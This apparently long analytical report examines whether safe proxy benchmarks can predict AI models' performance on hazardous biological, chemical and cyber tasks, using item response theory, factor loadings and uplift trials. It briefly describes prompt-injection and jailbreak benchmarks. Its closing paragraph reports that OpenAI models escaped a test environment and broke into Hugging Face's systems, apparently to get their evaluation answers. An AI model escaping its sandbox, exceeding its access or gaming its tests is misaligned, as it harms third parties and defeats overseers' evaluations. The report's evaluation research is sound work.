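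Much of the gap seems to come from scoring. The leaderboard data recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, while HELM recorded whether the model's answer was right. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of the three others 0.2, it scores 0.4 by the first method and 1 by the second. When the researchers rescored the leaderboard data by treating the most probable option as the model's answer, the overall scores came much closer together. But the remaining difference varied in size and direction between models and subjects, so no single adjustment would remove it.

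Linking to a hazardous target requires either some models that have attempted it or some target questions that are safe to ask. The safe questions would work only if they depended on the same ability as the dangerous ones. Even then, an expert would have to guess how difficult the dangerous questions are.

### When a question changes between versions

Differential item functioning occurs when a question is easier or harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a virology question would show it if one model family had seen the answer in training and another had not. A group that is better at virology would do better on all the virology questions, which is a difference in ability rather than a problem with any one question.

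In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard used the same idea to compare versions of a question. About 100 open models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered translated mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. The team fitted IRT separately for each language. Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5, but discrimination hardly did, with a correlation of about 0.1. The team doesn't think noise explains the low correlation for discrimination, because two halves of the model pool gave similar parameters within a language. Some of that agreement could have come from related models appearing in both halves.

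To check individual questions, Dhar and colleagues took the quarter whose difficulty ranks were most stable across languages, used them as anchors to put each language on the English scale, and tested the rest. On average, 48 per cent of the tested mathematics problems and 32 per cent of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. Among these, the typical shift was large enough to change a model's chance of success by about 38 percentage points. The percentages of affected questions leave out the anchors, which were chosen for their stability, so the share of all questions affected is probably lower.

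Translation is meant to preserve a question's meaning, so replacing a dangerous pathogen with a harmless one, or a practical procedure with a written question about it, will often change a task more than translation does. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a proxy question is as difficult as its hazardous counterpart, and has even less reason to assume that the two separate strong from weak models equally well. Science questions in MMLU kept their difficulty order somewhat better than questions in other subjects, which is mildly reassuring for biological and chemical tests.

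### Calibrating questions from a few related models

A test with thousands of questions can measure one model's ability precisely, but estimating the questions' parameters requires many respondents. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in those parameters was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, so halving the error took four times as many. Human tests can draw on large samples. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026), a simulation of human testing, uses 250 and 1,000 examinees. Studies of models have had fewer respondents, with about 100 models in Dhar and colleagues' study and 41 in Zhang and colleagues'. All else being equal, parameters estimated from 100 models have about three times the error of those estimated from 1,000 people.

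Many of the models are also variants of one another. If 300 models come from 30 families of ten, and answers to a given question correlate at 0.5 within a family, the sample gives only about as much information as 55 independent models for estimating how many get that question right. Human test-takers share teachers and textbooks, but they aren't as alike as variants of the same model. Querying the same model repeatedly doesn't help much either, because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it can reduce the noise in the model's answers but doesn't add new respondents.

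Analysts can learn more from each model by recording more than whether its answers are right. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding 50 models with answer probabilities to a sample of 100 improved estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with only right and wrong answers. But many developers don't release these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no simple probability to report. Xu and colleagues used the length of a model's written reasoning alongside whether its answers were right. Across more than 80 open models, stronger ones tended to write more, and including length improved predictions of unseen answers. That relationship could disappear if developers trained models to reason more briefly.

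The shortage of respondents matters most for hard questions. If 2 of 100 independent models answer a question correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, which spans more than three units of difficulty in the Rasch model. If the two successful models are versions of the same product, the estimate is even less certain. The most hazardous tasks are likely to produce data like this.

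## Whether a shared factor lets one task stand in for another

Even when a proxy and a target both depend strongly on the same latent factor, the possible error in treating the proxy's result as the target's is often larger than their high loadings might suggest. The loadings show how large that error could be.

### What the loadings imply

Suppose a single factor is the only thing the two tasks have in common. With the factor and both sets of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a model's scores are:

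proxy = λ₁f + u₁

target = λ₂f + u₂

Here f is the model's position on the factor, λ₁ and λ₂ are the loadings, and u₁ and u₂ are the remainders specific to each task. The correlation between two rescaled columns is the average, across models, of the product of the two scores. Multiplying out gives:

r = λ₁λ₂ × avg(f²) + λ₁ × avg(f × u₂) + λ₂ × avg(f × u₁) + avg(u₁ × u₂)

The average of f² is the factor's variance, which is 1. The other three averages are zero, because the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other. That leaves r = λ₁λ₂.

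Two loadings of 0.9 therefore give a correlation of 0.81. The factor explains 81 per cent of the variance in target scores, but the proxy explains only 0.81², or 66 per cent, because the proxy is an imperfect measure of the factor.

If target scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in a prediction is 20 × √(1 − 0.81²), or about 12 points. Suppose an evaluator regards a target score of 60 as dangerous, and the proxy result predicts a score of 45 for a new model. The threshold is then 15 points above the prediction, or about 1.3 typical errors. If errors follow a bell curve, the model has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring above 60. The table shows how this chance changes with the loadings when the prediction stays at 45.

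| Loading of each task | Correlation | Unexplained variance | Typical error (points) | Chance of exceeding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 19% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 34% | 11.7 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 59% | 15.4 | 16% |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 76% | 17.4 | 19% |

Using five proxies instead of one, each with a loading of 0.9 and independent task-specific variance, would reduce the typical error from 11.7 points to 9.5. No number of such proxies could reduce it below 8.7, because even knowing the model's position on the factor exactly would leave the target's task-specific variance.

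These calculations also treat the target's loading as known, though for most hazardous tasks it would be an expert's guess.

### Difficulty and the danger line

A correlation does not measure how much harder one task is than another. If every model scored 30 points higher on the proxy than on the target, the correlation would be 1, but an evaluator who read the proxy score as a target score would overestimate every model's target score by 30 points. Without the target's average and spread, which come from real target results, even an excellent proxy can only rank models. A developer that decides in advance which proxy score should cause concern is therefore relying on a judgement about relative difficulty as well as on the correlation.

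The evaluator also has to decide how close a predicted score can come to the danger line before it triggers further testing. In the example with a correlation of 0.81, suppose that the danger line is 60, target scores average 40 across models, and about 16 per cent of models score above 60. Flagging a model only when its predicted score reaches 60 would miss about half of the dangerous models, because a prediction from an imperfect proxy is always closer to the average than the proxy score is.

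A more cautious evaluator could lower the cutoff to a predicted score of about 41, so that a model just below it has only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. This catches nearly all the dangerous models, but it flags almost half of all models, and about two thirds of those flagged are not dangerous. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the follow-up is another day of testing, but they are much harder to accept if it is a months-long laboratory trial.

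Predictions are least useful for models close to the threshold, which are the ones the evaluator most needs to classify. BenchPress, for example, was much better at ordering models that were at least five points apart. Its accuracy on closer pairs would be roughly 56 per cent, only a little better than chance, based on the accuracy figures and pair counts that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report. This estimate is crude because the published figures are medians across benchmarks.

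### Testing substitution on safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether one benchmark score can replace another when a developer is choosing between models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. In R-Judge, a model judges whether a recorded series of agent actions is unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material it is working with, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent will complete.

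The three benchmarks all relate to agent safety, but they ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm and the worst score for recognising harmless records in R-Judge, where it correctly identified only 4 per cent of them. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so this disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a developer who swapped one for another could choose a different model.

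The study also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, the AgentHarm safety score and the R-Judge score for recognising harmless records had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the result from all 18 is unstable, because removing one developer's models moved it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

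Correlations can also change with the scoring rule, even when the questions are identical. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on F1, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, though it can't tell safe records from unsafe ones. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones correlated with MMLU at 0.71, but accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16.

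It helps to know the correlation among current frontier models, which is usually lower than the overall one, and whether the relationship holds for developers who weren't in the original data. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) tests the second with 34 models from ten developers. It leaves out one developer at a time, fits a line relating software-engineering scores to science scores for the other developers' models, and measures how well the line predicts the missing developer's results. An evaluator with target results from several developers could do the same. The check would be less informative about a training method that none of the ten had used, such as removing hazardous knowledge from the training data, which could lower a target score without changing the proxy score.

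### The specificity problem

Evaluators usually choose a biology task as a proxy for a biological target because they expect the two to share something specific to biology. A high correlation between them is poor evidence of this when there is a strong general factor.

The table gives invented loadings for a bifactor structure with a single group factor, for biology.

| Task | General factor | Biology factor |
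|---|---|---|
| Hazardous target | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Biology test | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Mathematics test | 0.92 | 0 |

The biology test correlates with the target at 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.72. The mathematics test correlates with it at 0.80 × 0.92, or 0.74. The mathematics test predicts the target slightly better, even though it contains no biology, because it measures general ability better.

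Something similar seems to happen with real benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the small sets of benchmarks that best recover all the other scores in their table, they found mostly reasoning and mathematics tests. This fits their finding that same-category benchmarks made no detectable difference to accuracy.

An evaluator who only wants to know roughly how capable a typical new model is can therefore use a mathematics test, which is cheap, easy to score and harmless. But that test can mislead when a model is unusual in the relevant subject. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large collection of biology papers, which raises it two standard deviations on the biology factor and leaves its general ability unchanged. With the loadings above and a spread of 20 points, its target score would rise by 14 points. Its biology test score would also rise, though it would be an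 imprecise measure of the change, and its mathematics score would stay the same.

An evaluator can test whether a proxy has a specific connection to a target by adjusting both for general capability and checking whether they still correlate. In the invented example, the biology test has a partial correlation of 0.31 with the target, and the mathematics test has a partial correlation of zero. Reliably detecting a partial correlation of 0.31 takes around 80 independent models, far more than are likely to have target scores.

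Wang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, using MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores to measure general capability. AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to get around a model's refusals. This is decent evidence of a specific connection, which makes sense because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. But the estimate comes from 19 models, and its interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. MMLU and GPQA Diamond also measure knowledge more than planning or tool use, so some of the remaining correlation could reflect general ability that the adjustment missed.

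After the same adjustment, none of the three safety scores correlated detectably with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But the samples were so small that the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so moderate correlations could easily exist.

### Tasks with many steps

A written proxy often tests one step at a time, whereas a hazardous target task may require a long series of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and mistakes cannot be corrected, the probability of completing n steps is pⁿ. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent then raises the chance of completing ten steps from 35 to 60 per cent.

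| Success on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A proxy that measures single steps could rank models perfectly here and still mislead an evaluator about how quickly danger is increasing. A rise in per-step success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small on the proxy, but it takes a model from nearly always failing a 50-step task to usually completing it.

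Small errors in measuring the proxy also become large errors in predicting the target. If the evaluator estimates that a model succeeds on 92 per cent of steps, give or take 3 points, the chance of completing ten steps could be anywhere from 31 to 60 per cent.

The steps of a real task are rarely equally hard. Suppose a model can guide someone through each of nine steps with 99 per cent reliability, but the tenth depends on hands-on skill and succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The chance of completing all ten is 18 per cent. An evaluator whose proxy covered only the nine easy steps would estimate 91 per cent. A proxy that covered all ten would also mislead if the evaluator used the average success rate per step, which is 91 per cent, because ten steps at that rate would give an overall chance of 39 per cent. For a task like this, an evaluator learns more from a test of the hardest step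 than from a broad test with a higher correlation.

The formula can also underestimate the danger. If each attempt at a step has a 90 per cent chance of success, and the user notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance, the success rate per step rises to 99 per cent. The chance of completing ten steps then rises from 35 to 90 per cent. Failures may also cluster among certain users. In the extreme case, where a model gets every step right for 90 per cent of users and fails the rest from the start, the overall chance is 90 per cent even without retries. An evaluator can't tell from single-step scores which case applies, so at least some tests need to run from beginning to end.

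### Deep and contingent explanations

The calculations so far have taken the shared factor as given, but whether an evaluator can rely on it for a new model also depends on why it exists.

In 2025, Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis for Epoch AI on the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly even weights on it, so this component looks like general capability.

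The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests of operating software and completing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". If the pattern is real, a proxy's errors will partly depend on which company developed the model. For example, a mathematics proxy would tend to underestimate Claude models on a target that involves operating software.

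The first component could arise in Burnham's "deep" world, where there is a single underlying ability, or in the "contingent" one, where developers improve separate abilities at the same time.

In these two cases, the same rise in a proxy score can accompany very different changes in the target score. Suppose that a proxy and a target both have loadings of 0.9, and that a new model's proxy score is 0.9 standard deviations higher than its predecessor's. The usual prediction is that its target score will be about 15 points higher. If the developer raised a single underlying ability by one standard deviation, the target score will rise by about 18 points. If the developer worked only on skills that the proxy requires and the target doesn't, the target score won't change. The developer could also work only on skills that the target requires and the proxy doesn't, and then the target score could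 rise with no change in the proxy score.

In a deep world, almost any test with a high loading would be a usable proxy, and the main concern would be the target's task-specific variance. In a contingent world, a proxy would have to draw on the same separately trained skills as the target. Progress on a hazardous target might then lag behind progress on the benchmarks, unless the target requires skills that paying customers want, such as planning experiments for a drug company.

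The best evidence for the deep explanation is that language models trained to predict ordinary web text outperformed specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks, without developers having to work on each task separately. High correlations between benchmarks are much weaker evidence, because both explanations predict them.

The case for the contingent explanation is mostly about how developers now train their models. Burnham notes that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and that its models then weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. He regards heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence than the Claude component. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe developers as focused on expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining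 Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method of choosing training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and reports that this improves the models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research linking the second factor in benchmark scores to how much a model has trained on similar tasks.

This evidence shows that targeted training works, but it doesn't show that the benefits stay within the targeted task. As Burnham points out, developers could be buying specialised data and still getting broad improvements from it. There is probably a good deal of general improvement, but some skills still need separate work. For a hazardous target task, the evaluator would have to know whether performance is limited by skills that improve generally or by skills that need separate work.

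Correlations alone are unlikely to show whether tasks share a general factor. If a single factor accounts for all the correlations among a set of tasks, the correlation between any two tasks is the product of their loadings on that factor, so for any four tasks r₁₂ × r₃₄ should equal r₁₃ × r₂₄. Van der Ven and Gremmen describe how psychologists used the difference between such products, called a tetrad difference, to test Spearman's theory of general intelligence. But a set of tasks can come very close to passing this kind of test without any general factor.

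Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated this with dice. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up some of 145 dice. Some dice counted towards several tests, but none counted towards more than five, so no die was common to all ten. He calculated the correlations between these tests and compared them with those from a different set of tests that did share a common group of dice. The average difference was only 0.016. Thomson estimated that it would take more than a thousand people to tell the two sets apart, and tables of frontier models have far fewer independent rows than that. When he and his students actually threw the dice 36 times, the results passed Spearman's test for a general factor.

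Thomson concluded that the existence of general ability was still an open question. According to *A Gaggle of g's*, a review of his dispute with Spearman, he accepted factor analysis as a way of describing scores and doubted only the causal claims based on it. The same distinction applies when one task stands in for another. Past correlations are enough to predict a model's score on one task from its score on the other if the model was built much like earlier ones, but predicting the score of a model trained differently requires knowing what caused the correlations.

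Burnham suggests testing the deep explanation with a benchmark that measures something unusual, to see whether general capability predicts the scores. But outsiders don't know what developers included in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which would make the published examples unrepresentative. Epoch AI now publishes such a comparison for the game Earthborne Rangers, plotting each model's score against the score predicted by its capability index. One game can't settle the question, but a collection of such tests could show how often general capability fails to predict an unfamiliar skill.

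### Estimating validity from task features

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to judge a proxy task from descriptions of it and the task it stands in for. They want to know when uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a harmful one. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without one.

In their example, experts rate each task on 18 features, using numbers between 0 and 1. Four features describe the thinking involved, such as complexity and the expertise required. Six cover knowledge of particular fields, four cover resources such as tools, and four cover risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. The similarity of two tasks is:

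S = Σ wₖaₖbₖ / (Σ wₖaₖ × Σ wₖbₖ)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two tasks' ratings on feature k, and wₖ is the weight given to that feature. A logistic curve then converts similarity into the probability that the proxy is valid:

P(valid) = σ(β₀ + β₁S)

The worked example compares designing a protocol for making a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dangerous biological materials. It reports a similarity of 0.78 and an 88 per cent chance that the proxy is valid.

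The 88 per cent is calculated from values that the paper assumes for illustration, β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59. The paper states that evaluators would have to estimate both from real results. With the assumed values, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 per cent chance of being a valid pair, and raising the similarity to 1 would increase this only to 91 per cent. The paper doesn't list the weights behind the 0.78, so nobody else can reproduce it.

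A more basic problem with the similarity formula is that identical tasks don't necessarily score 1. With equal weights that add up to 1, the harmless-protein task has a similarity of 1.22 to itself. Doubling all the weights would halve that score without changing the relative importance of any feature. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, avoids both problems by dividing by √(Σ wₖaₖ² × Σ wₖbₖ²). With equal weights, it gives 0.90 for the two tasks in the example and 1 for any task compared with itself.

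The paper is also inconsistent about how well a proxy must predict. The main text suggests an R² above 0.25 on held-out results, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of their variance. That corresponds to a correlation above about 0.5. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, which would explain about 6 per cent of the variance.

Either standard is too low for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. The earlier example had a predicted score of 45, a danger line at 60 and a spread of 20 points. With those figures, a correlation of 0.5 leaves a 19 per cent chance that the model is over the line, and a correlation of 0.25 leaves 22 per cent. With no correlation, the evaluator could only guess the average, also 45, and the chance would be 23 per cent.

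To estimate the curve, evaluators would need to know which pairs of tasks are valid. The proposed procedure measures uplift on many proxies and their targets, then calculates one correlation across all the pairs. But evaluators can't use a single correlation to tell valid pairs from invalid ones. They would need a separate correlation for each pair, based on results from several models. They would also need to measure uplift on the targets, which is what they were trying to avoid.

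Vaccaro and colleagues propose that an evaluator first show that a proxy predicts results on similar safe tasks, and only then extend the conclusion to less similar, hazardous ones. This is a reasonable way to eliminate bad proxies. If a test of protein protocols can't predict performance on a slightly different harmless protocol, an evaluator has little reason to trust it for a dangerous one. With enough safe tasks, an evaluator could also measure how quickly predictions get worse as similarity falls, and use that to estimate the error for the hazardous task.

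The estimate would still rely on the assumption that the 18 features include whatever separates the hazardous task from the safe ones. A safe task may match the hazardous one in complexity, expertise and equipment but differ in how much the training data covered it or how readily the model will help with it. The features in the example include neither of these differences.

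## What has been measured on hazardous tasks and their proxies

Researchers have tested many models for hazardous knowledge, fewer on simulations of hazardous tasks, and very few for how much they help people in a real laboratory. The relationship with general capability is therefore best measured for knowledge tests, which are the furthest of the three from real harm.

### Hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used test of weapons-relevant knowledge, with nearly 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover material that leads up to hazardous knowledge or is closely related to it, and the experts who wrote them left out anything too sensitive to publish. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses WMDP to measure ability because the questions look harmless and models rarely refuse them. It separately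 measures whether models comply with openly harmful requests.

The clearest evidence on how WMDP relates to general capability comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. The first component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

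The study scores every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model. On WMDP, a model that answers more questions correctly therefore gets a lower score, which is why these correlations are negative:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with capability score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

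For ordinary accuracy, the signs flip. More capable models knew more of the hazardous material, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

Those figures are about what any capability benchmark would get. If one component explains 70.8 per cent of the variance, a typical benchmark has a loading of √0.708, or about 0.84. QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, correlated with the capability score at 0.888, slightly higher than WMDP's biology questions. The correlations are therefore no evidence that WMDP measures something specific to weapons, or even to biology. The compute column suggests a simple explanation, that larger training runs produced models that knew more of everything. (It covers only the 21 models with compute estimates.)

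The models also covered a very wide range of ability, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. If the spread in ability among the strongest models were 30 per cent of the spread in the full set, the range-restriction formula would reduce a correlation of 0.875 to about 0.48. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. With 26 independent models, the 95 per cent interval for 0.875 runs from about 0.74 to 0.94, and allowing for models from the same family would widen it.

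Ren and colleagues conclude that a model's potential for weaponisation rises significantly as it becomes more capable overall. Relevant knowledge clearly increased with overall capability in the models they tested, but they didn't test whether someone could use that knowledge to do anything.

### Biology tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published equivalent correlations for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a partial substitute. It compares Beam, a model from the open-weight developer Reflection, with 12 other open models on a range of biology tests. The last two tests in the table are multi-step tasks that involve using bioinformatics software.

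| Test | Beam's score (%) | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 48.5 | 8th |
| Advanced biology research problems | 37.9 | 8th |
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 52.0 | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0 | 1st |
| First software task | 82.1 | 11th |
| Second software task | 27.9 | 11th |

An evaluator who used the pathogen questions as a proxy for the software tasks would have placed Beam first instead of eleventh. Other models were more consistent. Kimi K3 came first on the molecular biology questions, the research problems and the second software task, and was within one point of the top on the pathogen questions. These results would fit a general factor plus a good deal of task-specific variance, though Reflection reports scores and ranks without calculating correlations.

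Beam ranked first on the pathogen questions, but that rank alone means little. All 13 models scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent, and the top five were within one point of each other. With only 100 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a score of 61 per cent a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error, but not enough to rank the top five reliably.

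All 13 models also beat the expert reference score of 31 per cent. On the virology questions, experts scored 21.1 per cent, less than half of Beam's 52.0 per cent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that develops several of these tests, found that an unreleased OpenAI model outperformed every expert who took its Virology Capabilities Test. That model also scored 52.0 per cent, but the match is a coincidence because it took the full test, including questions with images, while Beam took a text-only part of a newer version.

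Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to such benchmarks and found that many tasks were no longer informative about strong models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average that includes many saturated questions can hide these gains, so evaluators who want a proxy for a hazardous target would do better to report the difficult tasks separately.

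### From questions to simulated tasks

Beam's results on the software tasks suggest that errors in using tools are one reason a model can know a subject and still do badly at the work. A multiple-choice test wouldn't detect these errors. On the first task, Beam passed 23 of 28 completed attempts. Four of the five failures were faulty designs and one was a refusal. Another two attempts ran out of time after Beam repeatedly called a tool with incorrect arguments, and Reflection excluded them from the score.

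Scores on this task were also close to the ceiling. It had only ten targets, and 11 of the 13 models, including Beam, solved every target at least once in three attempts. Three models passed every attempt. Beam's eleventh place therefore reflects occasional failures more than an inability to do the task.

On the second task, Beam averaged 27.9 per cent. Counting only the best of three attempts at each target raised its average to 51.6 per cent and its rank from eleventh to fifth. The best-of-three score is the better guide to danger when users can recognise a good answer, because they can keep trying until one appears, while the plain average is the better guide for novices who can't tell good answers from bad ones.

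In cybersecurity, too, a model's knowledge can improve without a matching change in its practical performance. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier had better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than earlier results suggested for Amazon's models, but that its risk was unchanged in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. This doesn't prove that the two tests measure different abilities, because the exercises may have been too hard. As the earlier example of saturation showed, a gain in a single ability can raise the score on an easy test a lot while hardly changing the score on a hard one.

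Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers more models, 18 from seven developers. The lab ran them on general benchmarks and on tests of cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, as one would expect if offensive skill rises with general capability. No model crossed the lab's early-warning line for cyber offence. For biology and chemistry, the lab couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed the line, and said that firmer conclusions would require detailed threat modelling.

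### CyberGym and the second factor

CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. It is one of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress score matrix, so its position on the matrix's two main factors is known.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that all 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first factor, general capability, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097. If the weights were equal, each would be 0.087. CyberGym scores therefore rise with general capability, as do scores on every other benchmark in the matrix, but CyberGym's weight could be anywhere from about half the equal value to slightly above it.

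The five benchmarks at one extreme of the second factor are CyberGym, two mathematics competitions and two tests of searching the web. Code-writing benchmarks such as BigCodeBench and MBPP+ are at the other extreme. Among models of equal general capability, those that are relatively good at writing code should therefore do relatively badly on CyberGym. The mathematics competitions are closer to CyberGym on this factor than the coding benchmarks are, although an expert choosing a proxy by content would probably have picked a coding benchmark.

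This is a reason to check a proxy against data, but a weak basis for choosing one. The researchers filled the matrix's many gaps with a two-factor method before extracting the factors, so the factors partly reflect predicted scores. When they checked the first factor against the published scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it. The second factor is less certain. Two benchmarks on CyberGym's side are 2026 competitions, while several on the other side are older, so the factor may partly separate new benchmarks from old ones.

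### A cyber trend beside a general index

The British AI Security Institute measures cyber ability by the length of task a model can complete without help. In May 2026, it found that this length had been doubling every few months, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The institute also reported that two models had exceeded this trend.

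General capability grew more steadily. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* explains that Epoch designed its Capabilities Index to capture a single capability factor. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The two trends don't establish that cyber ability has outpaced general capability, although it may have. If it has, a general benchmark would be an increasingly poor proxy for cyber risk.

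One obstacle is that task length and the index use different units. Task length grows exponentially and the index linearly, and no fixed rate converts one to the other. As a rough guide, if task length doubles every four months while the index gains 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 index points. A model that could complete tasks four times as long as the trend predicted would be two doublings ahead. General capability would explain the whole excess only if the model's index score were also about 9 points above the index's own trend.

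Both trends are also plotted against date. A model can be ahead of a cyber trend because it is unusually good at cyber tasks, or at everything, for its release date. To tell these apart, an evaluator would fit cyber task length against index score for many earlier models, then check whether the two new models lie above the fitted line by more than the usual scatter. If they do, something specific to cyber tasks has improved.

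The length of task a model can complete also depends on the success rate the evaluator requires, the tools provided and how long the model may work. A general index combines many benchmarks that other people ran under their own conditions. Because the index covers so many subjects, a large improvement in cyber ability alone would barely change it.

### Laboratory and live results

Earlier studies of whether language models help people with hands-on laboratory work were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The paper reports a randomised trial, led by Hong, of 153 novices, some of whom could use language models from mid-2025. The team registered its analysis plan before finding out which group had done better.

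Among novices with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. By then, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of protocols and troubleshooting. The completion rates showed no sign of the large laboratory benefit that an evaluator might have predicted from those tests.

The figures are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from models. About four of the 77 novices with models finished, compared with about five of the 76 without. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the group without models to 6 in favour of the group with them. In relative terms, novices with models could have been anywhere from a fifth as likely to almost three times as likely to finish. The trial would have needed around 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent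 chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

Modest help at each stage could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the sequence had four equally difficult stages. A completion rate of 6.6 per cent would then mean that about 51 per cent of people passed each one. If a model raised the pass rate at each stage to 60 per cent, completion would double to about 13 per cent, but a trial of this size would probably not detect the difference. Comparing how far people got would be more sensitive than counting how many finished.

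The written tests give a model a complete question and grade its answer, whereas a novice in the trial had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, recognise useful advice and carry it out by hand. The researchers point out that benchmarks don't show whether novices can draw out a model's expertise or apply it during a long task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question by having novices do biology tasks on a computer, with no laboratory work by hand.

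Reflection ran a small planning trial with novices and no laboratory work. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan, which an expert then graded. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1. The two models had nearly equal scores on the pathogen questions, but the trial is too small to show whether they help novices equally.

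The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory result for 2026 models had appeared by early October 2026. It found no detectable benefit, which is decent evidence that those models didn't transform what novices could do. That result is much weaker evidence about current models, which may give clearer advice, and about users with more practice using them.

In cybersecurity, some evidence comes from live systems, outside any planned test. According to CSIS, OpenAI reported that its models escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to obtain the answers to their own evaluation. The incident shows that those models could carry out a real attack under some conditions. But it doesn't give a success rate, and nobody knows how often other models would have failed in the same position, so it can't be entered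 in a score matrix like an ordinary result.

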